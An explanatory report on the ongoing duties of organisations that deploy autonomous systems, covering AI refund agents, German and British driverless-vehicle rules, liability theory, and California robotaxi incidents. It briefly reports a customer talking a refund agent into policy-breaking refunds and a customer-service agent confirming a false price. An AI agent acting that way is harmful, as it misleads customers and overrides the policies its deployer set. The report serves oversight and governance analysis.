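# Continuing operational duties of deployers who run autonomous AI systems

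## What a deployer is and which duties continue after launch

An organisation that runs an autonomous system can owe duties for as long as the system operates, even if it passed tests before launch. For decades, airlines have had to inspect and repair their aircraft, train their crews and report accidents. Lawmakers are now extending similar duties to companies that run driverless cars, drones and AI software. Much of the argument is about which duties are worth having, and whether they should fall on the company that runs a system or the one that built it.

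AI systems that handle refunds for retailers are now ordinary products. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes one that looks up an order, processes the refund and updates the customer's record with no human involved, and PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers the functions that AWS added to the same product line a year later. A retailer might test such a system on a few hundred old cases, find that it follows the refund policy, and switch it on. That test would be sound, but its results may not stay relevant for long.

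Another company usually trains and hosts the model behind the system, and it may replace that model with a newer version that the retailer never tested. In guidance on AI agents from an international meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask model developers to signal material changes, such as further training or an upgrade in capability, so that the companies running agents can renew their agents' credentials. Tools and permissions change too. The Amazon product lets a business connect extra tools through a common standard for linking AI models to other software, so a system that could only look up orders in March may be paying out money in June.

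Customers also learn what works on an agent. Amla (2026), a senior vice president at the IT-services company Kyndryl, tells of a customer who talked a customer-service agent into a refund and then left a glowing public review. The agent went on to approve refunds that broke company policy, although nobody had hacked it. The news site Digital Today attributes what appears to be the same case to Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM. Both companies sell help with managing AI, and the story is a little too neat, but the mechanism is plausible. An agent that carries memory from one conversation into the next can change its behaviour while its model stays the same.

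The attention of the people in charge is easier to overlook. For example, a clerk who spends two minutes reviewing each of 200 large refunds a day needs a little under seven hours. If the number of refunds doubles and the retailer hires nobody, the clerk must skip half of them or give each one a minute, which weakens the safeguard even though the software is the same. Bedard and colleagues (2026), whose work the Hitachi Research Institute summarises, found that productivity falls and more staff leave when employees must monitor several agents at once.

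### Deployers, providers and agents

The retailer in this example is the deployer, the organisation that runs an AI system under its own authority. The EU's AI Act defines "deployer" in nearly the same way. A provider is the company that develops an AI system or model and supplies it to others. One company can be both, as when a robotaxi firm writes its own driving software and runs the cars. In other cases one deployer uses several providers, such as one for the model, another for the agent software and a third for the cloud servers.

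An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. Bengio and colleagues define agents by their capacity for perception, planning, memory and execution. In *Liability for AI Agents*, the legal scholar Herbosch (2025) focuses instead on how little human oversight a system runs under, and deliberately includes systems with some oversight. His broader definition is useful here because a retailer's system should still count as an agent if a clerk clicks "approve" once a day.

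A continuing duty is an obligation that lasts as long as the system is in use. Some continuing duties recur on a schedule, like inspections, while others require action only after an event, like the duty to report a crash. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that approval for deployment cannot be a single decision, because the case for it needs reassessment while the agent operates.

### Six kinds of duty

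The duties that regulators and scholars have proposed or imposed fall into six kinds.

| Duty | A fleet of driverless cars | A refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Cleaning and recalibrating the cars' sensors | Correcting the policy pages and price lists that the agent reads |
| Supervision staffing | Keeping enough trained remote staff on shift for the number of cars on the road | Keeping enough clerks on duty to review large refunds before payment |
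| Updating | Installing new driving software and checking it on local roads | Repeating the refund tests when the provider replaces the model |
| Logging | Recording what the sensors detected and what remote staff did | Recording each request, each payment and who approved it |
| Incident reporting | Telling the road regulator about a collision | Telling the provider and affected customers about wrongful refusals |
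| Stopping | Taking the cars off the road during a flood | Cutting the agent's access to payments and cancelling refunds in the queue |

Maintenance and updating overlap, but either can fail without the other. Maintenance keeps a system, and whatever it relies on, in its intended condition, while updating deliberately changes the system. Much software maintenance involves the information around the system. Fortune (2026) reported Amazon's explanation of one incident in its retail business: an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon was disputing press accounts of its AI troubles at the time, and Fortune also cited internal documents that differed from its explanation. If that explanation is right, Amazon could have prevented the error by correcting a wiki page, without changing any model. Digital Today reported that a drinks maker's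 AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus units.

Most proposals mention monitoring, but the table has no row for it because the word covers several duties. Someone has to be on shift, the system has to produce a log (an automatic record of what it did and when), and a person who notices trouble has to tell someone who can act. A company can do any of these without the others. For example, if it keeps complete logs but nobody reads them, they will help investigators after an incident but prevent very little.

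Deployers often stop their agents. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, describes a case at Who Gives A Crap, a toilet-paper company. The company emailed a customer that a subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The "24" was a typing error for 48, so the real increase was about 5%, but when the customer asked, the company's agent confirmed that the price would more than double. The company suspended the agent. In a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, reported in ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*, 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. Sinch, a company that sells communications software, commissioned the survey, and a rollback can follow a disappointing trial as easily as a harmful mistake, so the figure is poor evidence about harm. It does suggest that deployers should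 expect to need a stop function, meaning a way to halt a system or cancel its pending actions at once.

### Keepers, strict liability and duties of care

Such duties rest on a legal idea much older than AI, that whoever runs something hazardous for their own benefit must look after it. They chose to expose other people to the hazard, they profit from it, and they are close enough to keep it in order. In German road law, the *Halter*, or keeper, runs a vehicle for their own account and is responsible for its condition. Keepers of self-driving vehicles also have statutory duties.

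Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, explores a comparison between AI systems and animals. Under traditional common law, a farmer whose pet wolf kills a neighbour's chickens must pay for them, even if the wolf had always been tame. If the animal is a Chihuahua, the farmer generally pays only if he knew that this particular dog was dangerous. Scherer suggests that courts might treat autonomous weapons like wolves and systems with a proven safety record like domestic animals. On its own, the rule for dogs would work badly for software, because a retailer could avoid liability for its agent's harmful behaviour by never reading the logs that would reveal it. Scherer's comparison with employees avoids this problem. American employers generally must take care when hiring and supervising staff, and a deployer could have the same duty when choosing and supervising an AI system.

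The wolf's owner is strictly liable, so he pays for the harm whether or not he was at fault. The employer has a duty of care, which means it must take reasonable precautions and is at fault if it neglects them. Suppose a yearly inspection costs a deployer $10,000 and prevents accidents that would cost victims $30,000 on average. A strictly liable deployer saves $20,000 on average by inspecting, so it has a reason to inspect even if no regulator requires it. A deployer under a duty of care will inspect if it expects a court to count the inspection as a reasonable precaution. Strict liability therefore needs no list of duties, but it works only where the deployer understands its own risks and can pay for the harm, and where victims can show what caused their injury.

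Strict liability and fault liability can both apply to one accident. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, 2019) describes a retailer that keeps its delivery drones flying in a foreseeable storm, and the wind brings one down on a passer-by. The retailer may be strictly liable because it operates drones, and also at fault for not suspending the flights.

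The position is different for the refund agent. The group, which the European Commission had set up as an independent adviser, reserved strict liability for technology that may typically cause significant harm. For the time being, that meant mainly things that move in public spaces, such as vehicles and drones. The group also observed that strict liability typically covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss. A customer who loses money to a refund agent would therefore have to rely on a contract or show that the retailer neglected a duty, so a list of duties matters more for most software agents than for cars.

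The group did want victims to have another way to get compensation. Where a machine does the work of a human helper, the operator (their word for the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation) would be liable for the machine as it would be for the helper. A hospital would then have to compensate a patient whom a surgical robot injured through an unforeseeable malfunction, even if the hospital had taken every precaution. How far this would help the refund customer depends on national law, since countries differ widely in when they hold an employer liable for its staff.

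### Two lists of duties

The expert group wanted operators to owe duties of care even where the technology poses no increased risk to others. These duties are to choose the right system for the task and for the operator's own skills, to monitor the system, and to maintain it. In one of the group's examples, an airline buys a plane whose autopilot contains a new AI element. In very exceptional circumstances, the software may crash the plane unless the pilot disables it by hand. The airline must learn about the feature, monitor the plane, train its pilots, and see that they share their experience of the software. The manufacturer must alert the airline to the risk and keep monitoring the product once it is on the market.

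A company may have to choose again after launch, as when a retailer gives its refund agent a new task. The list has no heading for incident reporting, and it mentions stopping only in the drone example. The group was more specific about logging. It wanted producers to build recording into a product where the risk justifies the cost and the intrusion on privacy, as it thought was the case for driverless cars but not for a talking doll. If a car's owner then withholds its data after a collision, a court should presume that the data would have proved the victim's point, unless the owner shows otherwise. An owner who loses only because the car never recorded the data could recover the money from the producer.

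Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), started from a different worry. Negligence law depends on what people could have foreseen, and AI-based robots, a term he stretches to cover pure software, behave in ways that even their designers cannot foresee. Courts would struggle to say how much care is enough. He proposed fixing the level of care in advance, with three requirements:

- Monitoring would rely on software that raises an alarm when a robot behaves unusually, much as security teams detect new kinds of attack. For the refund agent, a sudden jump in approvals might set it off. A duty to warn potential victims would follow.
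- Emergency brakes would let a person shut the robot down or switch off its intelligence. Rachum-Twaig added that a careless remote shutdown could itself be negligent, which is easy to picture with a car in moving traffic.
- Patching would oblige the responsible company to go on supporting robots, and to recall and correct faulty ones where possible. He expected this to be harder than an ordinary recall, because robots that learn from different experiences may not share the same fault.

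A company that neglected these requirements would be presumed negligent. If it met them, it would be protected from certain claims, such as product liability, and the victim would have to prove actual negligence.

The two lists differ on that reward for compliance. The expert group considered presuming that a company was not at fault if it had complied with safety regulations, but rejected the idea because its members thought the technology moves too fast and companies have to react to new threats sooner than any rule-maker could. They kept only the penalty, under which breaking a safety rule shifts the burden of proof onto the company. Their caution seems right for AI agents, since one year's list of precautions may miss the next year's main danger. Under Rachum-Twaig's scheme, a company has the advantage of knowing beforehand what it must do, which a small deployer may value more than a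 large one. Herbosch doubts that AI calls for anything so new, arguing that it mostly resembles traditional products and that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, needs targeted refinement rather than an overhaul.

### Who is better placed to act

Rachum-Twaig assigned building brakes and writing patches largely to designers, although he accepted that an operator will sometimes be better placed to press the brake. How to divide such duties between providers and deployers is the central dispute in this field. Deployers control how a system is used because they pick the task, grant the permissions and see the context. Providers control the model, know its faults from their own tests, and are often the only ones who can correct them. For example, a provider has no way of knowing that a retailer using its model has changed its returns policy, but the retailer cannot retrain the model.

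The expert group discussed at length whether the producer or the keeper of a driverless car should bear strict liability. Its members saw two reasons to choose the producer: malfunctions will replace human error as the main cause of accidents, and the producer can prevent them most cheaply. They also saw reasons to choose the keeper, who decides when, where and why to use the car, benefits directly from it, and would end up paying for the producer's insurance through the car's price anyway. They concluded that strict liability should fall on either the "frontend operator", who decides on the use, or the "backend operator", who continuously defines the system's features and supports it, depending on which has more control over the risk.

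For a refund agent, that test may give a different answer for each kind of mistake. The retailer sets the refund limit, while the provider has more influence over how easily a persuasive customer can sway the model. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) favours a single responsible operator for high-risk systems, roughly those that face the strictest rules in the EU's AI Act. Victims would then know whom to sue, but the operator might have to pay for a fault that only someone else could repair. Bengio and colleagues divide the work among the companies involved. For permissions, the agent's developer builds in checks that run before the agent uses a tool, the deployer decides which actions need fresh authorisation, and the cloud company supplies an isolated environment to run the agent in. This is the most realistic of the three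 approaches for preventing accidents, because it gives each company work it can do. However, it is guidance and does not settle who pays when two of those companies blame each other.

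## German and British rules for running vehicles without a driver

When a driverless vehicle injures someone in Germany, its keeper is liable even if the manufacturer caused the fault. German law also sets how often the keeper must inspect the vehicle, who may carry out the inspections and how long to keep the records. Britain has chosen to license the companies that run the vehicles but has not yet written most of the detailed rules.

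In 2021 the German parliament added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. The transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr) supplied the detail in a regulation, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022), which parliament amended in May 2026. The new sections and the regulation both concern what engineers call Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves under certain conditions and can bring themselves to a safe stop when something goes wrong.

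### Getting a vehicle onto the road

In Germany, the manufacturer first applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority for an operating permit for the vehicle. The keeper then chooses the roads where the vehicle will run and asks the authority of the federal state to approve them as an operating area. With the permit, the approval and proof of insurance, the keeper can register the vehicle. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs a passenger-transport permit (Kizilirmak, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, 2026).

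Section 1d of the Act defines the terms, and section 1e lists what the vehicle must be able to do. It must drive without constant supervision. If it reaches the limits of its abilities or loses its radio link, it must enter a "minimal-risk state", which means stopping in the safest place it can find with its hazard lights on. The vehicle also needs a stop function that works at any time. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), let only the technical supervisor use it. The Act as passed also lets passengers use it, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service.

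Operating limits are the places and conditions in which a system may run, and the German version is the operating area. Before approving one, the state authority must find that the vehicle can handle those roads alone and will not endanger people much more than ordinary local traffic does. The keeper must prove that somebody can switch off the driving function at any time, and must declare that the necessary staff and equipment are in place. As a precaution, the authority can ban passengers and freight for an initial period.

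Sections 1f and 1g contain the duties and the data rules. The rest cover driving functions activated after purchase (1h), test permits (1i), the ministry's power to issue the regulation (1j), military and emergency vehicles (1k), and an evaluation of the law (1l).

### Keeper, technical supervisor and manufacturer

The Act and the regulation split the six kinds of duty roughly as follows.

| Duty | Keeper | Technical supervisor | Manufacturer |
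|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Inspects and repairs the vehicle | Assesses the status signals it sends | Writes the maintenance instructions |
| Supervision staffing | Appoints the supervisor and provides a control room | Contacts passengers when the vehicle stops itself | Offers training for the staff |
| Updating | Activates no new driving function without approval | Documents assistants' yearly training, which covers major changes | Keeps the electronics secure against attack for as long as the vehicle runs |
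| Logging | Stores the vehicle's data | Records why the vehicle stopped itself | Writes a security plan for the data store |
| Incident reporting | Reports changes in staff or conditions, and hands over data on request | – | Reports tampering to the authorities |
| Stopping | Takes the vehicle off the register if it has no approved area | Switches off the driving function when the vehicle signals the need | Builds a vehicle that can stop itself |

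The technical supervisor is always a human, and a keeper with the right qualifications can do the job personally. A keeper who appoints someone else is still responsible for making sure the work gets done.

Suppose a parked lorry blocks a shuttle's lane and the only way past crosses a solid line. The shuttle stops, proposes crossing the line and sends data about the scene. If the supervisor judges this safe and approves it, the shuttle does the steering. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, a human helps from a distance while the system controls its own actions. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must reject it and enter the minimal-risk state.

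Section 14 of the regulation requires a supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. Supervisors also need training from the manufacturer, a driving licence for that class of vehicle, and no more than three penalty points. Assistants can share the work if the keeper agrees. They need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade rather than an engineering qualification, but they must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

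Neither section 13 nor section 14 sets a supervision ratio, meaning the number of vehicles for each person on duty. The ratio is limited indirectly, because the state authority must withdraw its approval if nobody can be relied on to stop the vehicle or release a manoeuvre. Ten vehicles that each needed three minutes of help twice an hour would fill a supervisor's hour, even if no two requests overlapped. A keeper with that workload would struggle to show that help was available at all times. But the authority would have to work this out itself from the keeper's data, and keepers have no set ratio to use when planning a fleet.

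### One shuttle over 90 days

Suppose a bus company registers a driverless shuttle on 1 March and runs it every day. Each morning, before any passengers board, section 13 requires a member of staff to take the shuttle on a short test drive to activate its systems, then check the brakes, steering, lights, wheels and tyres, chassis, sensors, safety electronics and mechanical safety systems.

On a literal reading of section 13, everyone who carries out an inspection, including the morning one, must be a master mechanic, or else an engineer or certified technician with at least three years' work in the motor trade. They must also have completed the manufacturer's training and supplied a certificate of conduct. If the morning check takes half an hour per shuttle, a depot with ten shuttles needs five hours of qualified staff time before the first trip of the day.

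On 12 April a sensor fails and the shuttle stops itself at the roadside. The supervisor speaks to the passengers, then must find out what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary before allowing the shuttle to leave the minimal-risk state. The supervisor records the answer. Because a defect caused the stop, a human must drive the shuttle until someone has properly repaired it. The mechanic writes and signs a report on the repair. If the stationary shuttle were endangering traffic, the company would have to clear it from the road at once and investigate afterwards from the stored data.

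The first full inspection is due on 30 May, 90 days after registration, and follows the manufacturer's operating manual. The report has to describe every defect and repair, including the April sensor. The company keeps the report on file and sends it to the authorities only if they ask. A separate general roadworthiness test is due within six months of registration, by 1 September. The company must have written instructions for all this work and make sure staff follow them.

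The oddest rule in section 13 requires the company to keep each report for six months and then delete it. The company will delete the May report at the end of November, so an official who visits on 1 December will find only two full-inspection reports, from 28 August and 26 November. If a sensor mounting has been loosening gradually since spring, those two reports may not reveal it. The rule is probably meant to protect personal data, since signed reports identify staff and the same section refers to the EU's privacy rules. Still, six months is short for a safety record, and the EU AI Act makes the same period a minimum for logs.

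The keeper's checklist covers parts that wear out or break, but it does not include checking how new driving software behaves on local roads. The federal authority must consent to changes to an approved vehicle before they are used, so the regulator and, in practice, the manufacturer judge those changes. A bus company may know that the junction outside a hospital is confusing, but section 13 does not require it to test the new software there.

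### Data, inspections and withdrawal

The German government's bill listed 13 kinds of vehicle data that the keeper has to store, separately from the signed reports. They include position, speed, weather, software version, the quality of the radio link and any outside commands the vehicle received. The keeper has to store them when the supervisor intervenes, when the vehicle has an accident or a near miss, when it swerves or changes lane unexpectedly, and when operations break down. Records of near misses are valuable because a small fleet may go years without a serious accident.

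The authorities can demand these data, but the keeper's duties in section 13 and the bill do not include reporting a crash unprompted. An authority that does not ask for the data may therefore not learn of a series of near misses until a collision occurs. However, the state authority can check at any time whether the keeper still meets the conditions of approval, or send an outside expert to do so. The federal authority can do the same with the manufacturer, and can require access to its software and algorithms.

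The state authority must withdraw the approval if the staff or equipment required by sections 13 and 14 are no longer in place, or if the vehicle drives itself outside its area. If the road has a temporary problem, such as missing lane markings, the authority can suspend the approval. Under the bill, a company that challenges a withdrawal must keep the vehicle off the road while the case continues, so withdrawal is a serious threat even to a company that is able to fight it in court. Withdrawal is a severe response to a late inspection report, but the authority can attach new conditions to the approval for lesser failings.

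### What the duties cost, and how many vehicles have approval

The German government estimated in 2021 that complying with its bill on driverless vehicles would cost businesses about €10.8 million a year, plus a one-off €2 million. Keepers would bear €10.5 million of the yearly cost and all of the one-off cost, and manufacturers only about €300,000 a year. Public authorities would spend another €1.6 million a year. These figures exclude permit fees, and the government could not yet estimate the fees for operating areas. The split between keepers and manufacturers is plausible, because a manufacturer can write one manual for a whole model while a keeper pays for inspections every morning. The totals are less useful because the bill's summary gives no cost per vehicle.

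Nobody has been able to compare these estimates with experience. On 27 April 2026 the Federal Motor Transport Authority told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that no vehicle in Germany held a Level 4 operating permit. A state authority can approve an operating area only for a vehicle that has a permit, so there should have been no areas with regular approval either.

That is the latest official count, and news since then points to more testing. Kizilirmak wrote in September that German services were still mostly trials and pilots, while more than 8,000 robotaxis were running commercially in over 20 cities in countries including the United States and China. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had just announced test drives in Munich and hoped to open a public service there towards the end of 2027. Volkswagen plans to start series production of its driverless van in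 2027, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026). In November another shuttle received a permit to test on public roads, according to the headline of idw's *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße* (2026).

Test vehicles provide little evidence of how section 13 works. When they drive themselves, a technical supervisor must be on site and monitor them constantly, and the federal authority can exempt them from the whole regulation except the sections on data and test permits. Germany therefore has almost no experience of deployers carrying out its very detailed list of duties, so nobody can yet say whether a 90-day inspection prevents accidents in driverless vehicles.

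The studies and industry statements that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages collected suggest that Germany has few driverless vehicles on its roads mainly because common international rules and technical standards are lacking, rather than because of the list of duties in German law. Without them, a manufacturer that builds to German requirements cannot sell enough vehicles abroad to cover its costs.

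### The keeper's liability

Section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act makes a keeper strictly liable for injury and property damage that arise from running the vehicle. The only exception is force majeure, which does not normally include a technical defect or an error by the automated system. The keeper is therefore liable if staff skip the morning check and a dirty sensor fails to detect a cyclist, but also if staff do everything properly and the software wrongly predicts the cyclist's path. In either case, the cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without first establishing what caused the accident.

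The duties in section 13 still serve a purpose even though a keeper who is liable for every accident already has a reason to inspect. Insurance is compulsory, and once an insurer pays the claims, a skipped check costs the keeper money only through the premium. Strict liability is also capped, though the 2021 reform doubled the limit to €10 million for personal injury. Finally, liability arises only after an accident, whereas the authority can act on a missing inspection report before anyone is hurt.

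Breaking a duty can also give the victim a second claim, based on fault. In the first version of the accident, the cyclist may have such a claim because the keeper neglected the maintenance that the Act requires. The ceiling does not apply to fault-based claims. But the cyclist has to show what the keeper failed to do, and if the case starts eight months after the accident, the keeper will normally have deleted the inspection reports, as section 13 requires.

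After an ordinary crash, German law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. It makes no such presumption about a technical supervisor, so a victim would have to prove that the supervisor was negligent. This seems fair to an employee who may be handling several vehicles and sees only what they transmit. Victims lose little, because they can still claim against the keeper.

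In the second version of the accident, the keeper's insurer pays the cyclist and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer whose software failed. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, such attempts often fail because insurers have limited access to the vehicle's data and software faults are hard to prove. When they fail, keepers pay for the bad software through their premiums, and the manufacturer has less incentive to correct it. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and makes faults in complex systems easier to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

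### Britain's operator licence

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also divides duties between two roles. An "authorised self-driving entity", which will often be the provider, is responsible for how a vehicle drives throughout its working life. When a vehicle travels with nobody on board in charge of it, a deployer licensed as a "no-user-in-charge operator" must oversee the journey. One company can hold both roles. The deployer's tasks include keeping the vehicle roadworthy and dealing with breakdowns, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

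The government set out its thinking on the licence in another call for evidence, the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), which ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026. An applicant will have to show good repute, sound finances and competence. To judge repute, officials might consider criminal convictions and whether the company has misled a regulator anywhere in the world. The German regulation focuses on individuals and requires certificates of conduct and driving records. The British test seems better suited to a large robotaxi company, because the company's record in other countries is more informative than its mechanics' driving records. The financial test is also sensible, since a company running out of money may be tempted to save on maintenance and night shifts.

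The licence's central requirement is that deployers can detect problems during a journey and respond to them. A passenger may fall ill, a load may shift, or the police may need to move the vehicle. The department expects deployers to monitor their vehicles and, depending on the service, to talk to passengers remotely or send out a support vehicle. Deployers can contract out maintenance and even remote operations, but they will keep the legal responsibility.

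British regulators will have more penalties to choose from than German officials have under the AFGBV's approval rules. They can issue fines, order a company to comply or put things right, and change, suspend or withdraw its licence. Misleading them about safety can be a crime. Separate inspectors will investigate accidents to establish the cause without assigning blame, as inspectors already do for aircraft and trains.

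Germany's approach is easier to enforce. An official can see within minutes whether a company has a signed report from the last 90 days, while judging its ability to respond to problems takes expertise and argument. Britain's approach covers more of what goes wrong when nobody is driving, and it can still apply when the technology changes. The expert group worried that fixed lists of precautions would become outdated. To combine the two approaches, a British licence could require a daily check, a full inspection at fixed intervals, and a staged breakdown to test the control room.

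### What Britain has not decided

Much about operator licensing was still undecided, and the call for evidence included 26 questions on it. The department asked what training remote assistants need, whether to regulate their working hours, and what limits to place on contracting out. It also asked what factors, "if any", should determine how many vehicles one remote assistant may support at once, so it had not yet decided whether to set a limit. California already has rules on remote support.

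A fixed number of vehicles would be simple to check, but the right number depends on the service. Twenty might be manageable on a fixed route around a business park but too many in central London on a Friday night. A limit on how long a vehicle may wait for help would follow the risk more closely, and a deployer could prove compliance from its logs. The department wants remote assistance never to be safety-critical, so a slow answer should leave a vehicle stuck rather than dangerous. A stuck vehicle could still cause harm if it blocks a fire station or if its passenger is having a heart attack.

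In June 2026 the government began consulting on draft safety principles that will set the driving standard, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). It had also promised to consult on the whole draft framework in the second half of 2026, according to GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework*. The Department for Transport was aiming to have the secondary legislation, the detailed rules under the Act, by the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the licensing scheme is not yet in force in late 2026, and the question about remote assistants has no binding answer.

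Passengers may be able to ride sooner under a separate scheme, which lets the government issue permits for automated passenger services. In London, a permit also needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. According to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), companies were testing vehicles there in October 2026 and hoped to carry passengers before the end of the year. If they succeed, London will have driverless services before Britain has licensed operators, and the conditions attached to each permit will have to cover what the missing rules would. The committee heard that coordination with the emergency services was poor and that there were no convincing plans for a passenger who is taken ill or attacked. It wants Transport for London to insist on such plans before it consents. Transport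 for London has said it will publish guidance on how it will decide, but has not said when.

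## Robotaxis in California and the staff who support them remotely

California has far more experience with driverless services than Germany or Britain. Waymo carried 1.37 million passengers there in September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Two of the worst failures by robotaxi companies also happened in California, one in reporting a crash and the other in responding to cars that needed help.

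The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing driverless cars and for running them commercially. Its rules apply to the "manufacturer", but Waymo and its former rival Cruise each developed their own driving software and ran the cars, so each was both provider and deployer. The German disputes between keeper and manufacturer therefore hardly arise.

### Cruise and the collision of October 2023

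In August 2023 a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders and stalled at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV could suspend or revoke the company's permit but had no milder formal power, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

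On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the software had not detected that a person was underneath the car.

Cruise showed DMV officials a video of the crash the next day. The DMV later complained that the video had ended at the first stop, before the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had meant to play the whole video but a poor internet connection had interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging to the officials. On either account, the officials left without learning about the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company never regained them.

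In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay fines of $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, which had received crash reports that left out the dragging. In November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid another $500,000 to defer prosecution.

All three fines concerned incident reporting. The dragging itself was a failure to stay stopped, because a car that has just hit someone should stay still until a person has checked around it. Cruise addressed that fault by recalling 950 cars to update how their software responds after a collision. Its logging worked well, since the cameras had recorded the whole event. But good recordings are of little use to a regulator that relies on the deployer to provide them if the deployer leaves out the important part.

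The fines came to about $2.1 million, which is very little for General Motors. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer carry passengers without a driver in California, where it had built its business. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024.

### Waymo's cars in the power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The California State Assembly paper counts 1,593 times that a Waymo car stopped for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the cars leave the streets.

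Waymo explained a few days later that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and cars waited in already congested streets. This precaution is reasonable at one broken traffic light, but it caused much of the trouble during the power cut because hundreds of cars relied on the same small group of people.

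The number of remote assistants on duty became public in February 2026, when Waymo wrote to Senator Edward Markey after a Senate hearing. It reported about 70 on duty at any given time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or one assistant for about 43 cars. Several senators were worried that some of the assistants work in the Philippines, but the number on duty mattered more in the power cut than their location.

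### How many assistants a fleet needs

The following example is illustrative and does not use Waymo's own request rates, but it shows why one assistant for 43 cars can be ample on most days and hopeless on a few. The average number of busy assistants is:

vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car sends one help request every two hours, and each request takes an assistant two minutes. On average, about 17 assistants are busy at any time (1,000 cars × 0.5 requests per hour × 1/30 hour per request). If a power cut makes requests ten times as frequent, that number rises to about 167.

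A company needs more staff than the average workload requires, because requests sometimes cluster by chance. Under Erlang C, the standard formula for call-centre queues, about a third of requests would have to wait with 20 assistants on duty, but only about 4% with 25. So 25 assistants, or one for every 40 cars, would give good service on an ordinary day.

In the tenfold surge, the same 25 people can handle 750 requests an hour, while 1,000 moving cars would make 5,000. Cars waiting for help make no new requests, so the queue levels off when only 150 cars are still moving. At five requests an hour each, those cars make the 750 requests that the staff can handle. The other 850 cars stand still and wait a little over an hour on average. Most of the fleet would be stuck within half an hour of the lights going out.

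A fixed supervision ratio relies on cars needing help at different times, so it fails when one cause affects many cars at once. A regulator could cover this surge by requiring one assistant for every six cars, but about 150 of the 167 assistants would then have nothing to do on a normal day. Few companies would pay for that, and bored staff may not be much help when the surge comes.

Sharing staff between cities helps a little. If 1,000 cars in a fleet of 3,000 are affected by the power cut and the rest run normally, the fleet needs about 200 assistants rather than 500. That is still nearly three times as many as Waymo had on duty.

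Reducing the number of requests is cheaper than hiring more assistants. The company can stop accepting passengers and park its cars as soon as the queue starts to lengthen, and it can call in trained staff from other jobs. It can also change the software so that fewer cars need to ask for help. An update that removed nine requests in ten would bring the number of busy assistants in the example back to 17. After the power cut, Waymo updated its cars to help them handle dark traffic signals. But such an update may not help with the next correlated fault, which could be something else, such as a mobile network failure that also prevents the assistants from reaching the cars.

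The power cut therefore strengthens the case for limiting waiting times rather than ratios, in Britain as well as in California. A company should also have to rehearse withdrawing its cars.

### The rules of April 2026

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the new rules California adopted on 28 April 2026. Work on the rules began in 2024, well before the power cut. They put into effect a 2024 state law that responded to complaints from San Francisco's public-safety officials.

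The rules cover remote assistants as well as remote drivers, who steer or brake a vehicle in real time from somewhere else. Companies must train and certify their assistants and tell the DMV who they are. Both kinds of staff must be able to immobilise a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency responders.

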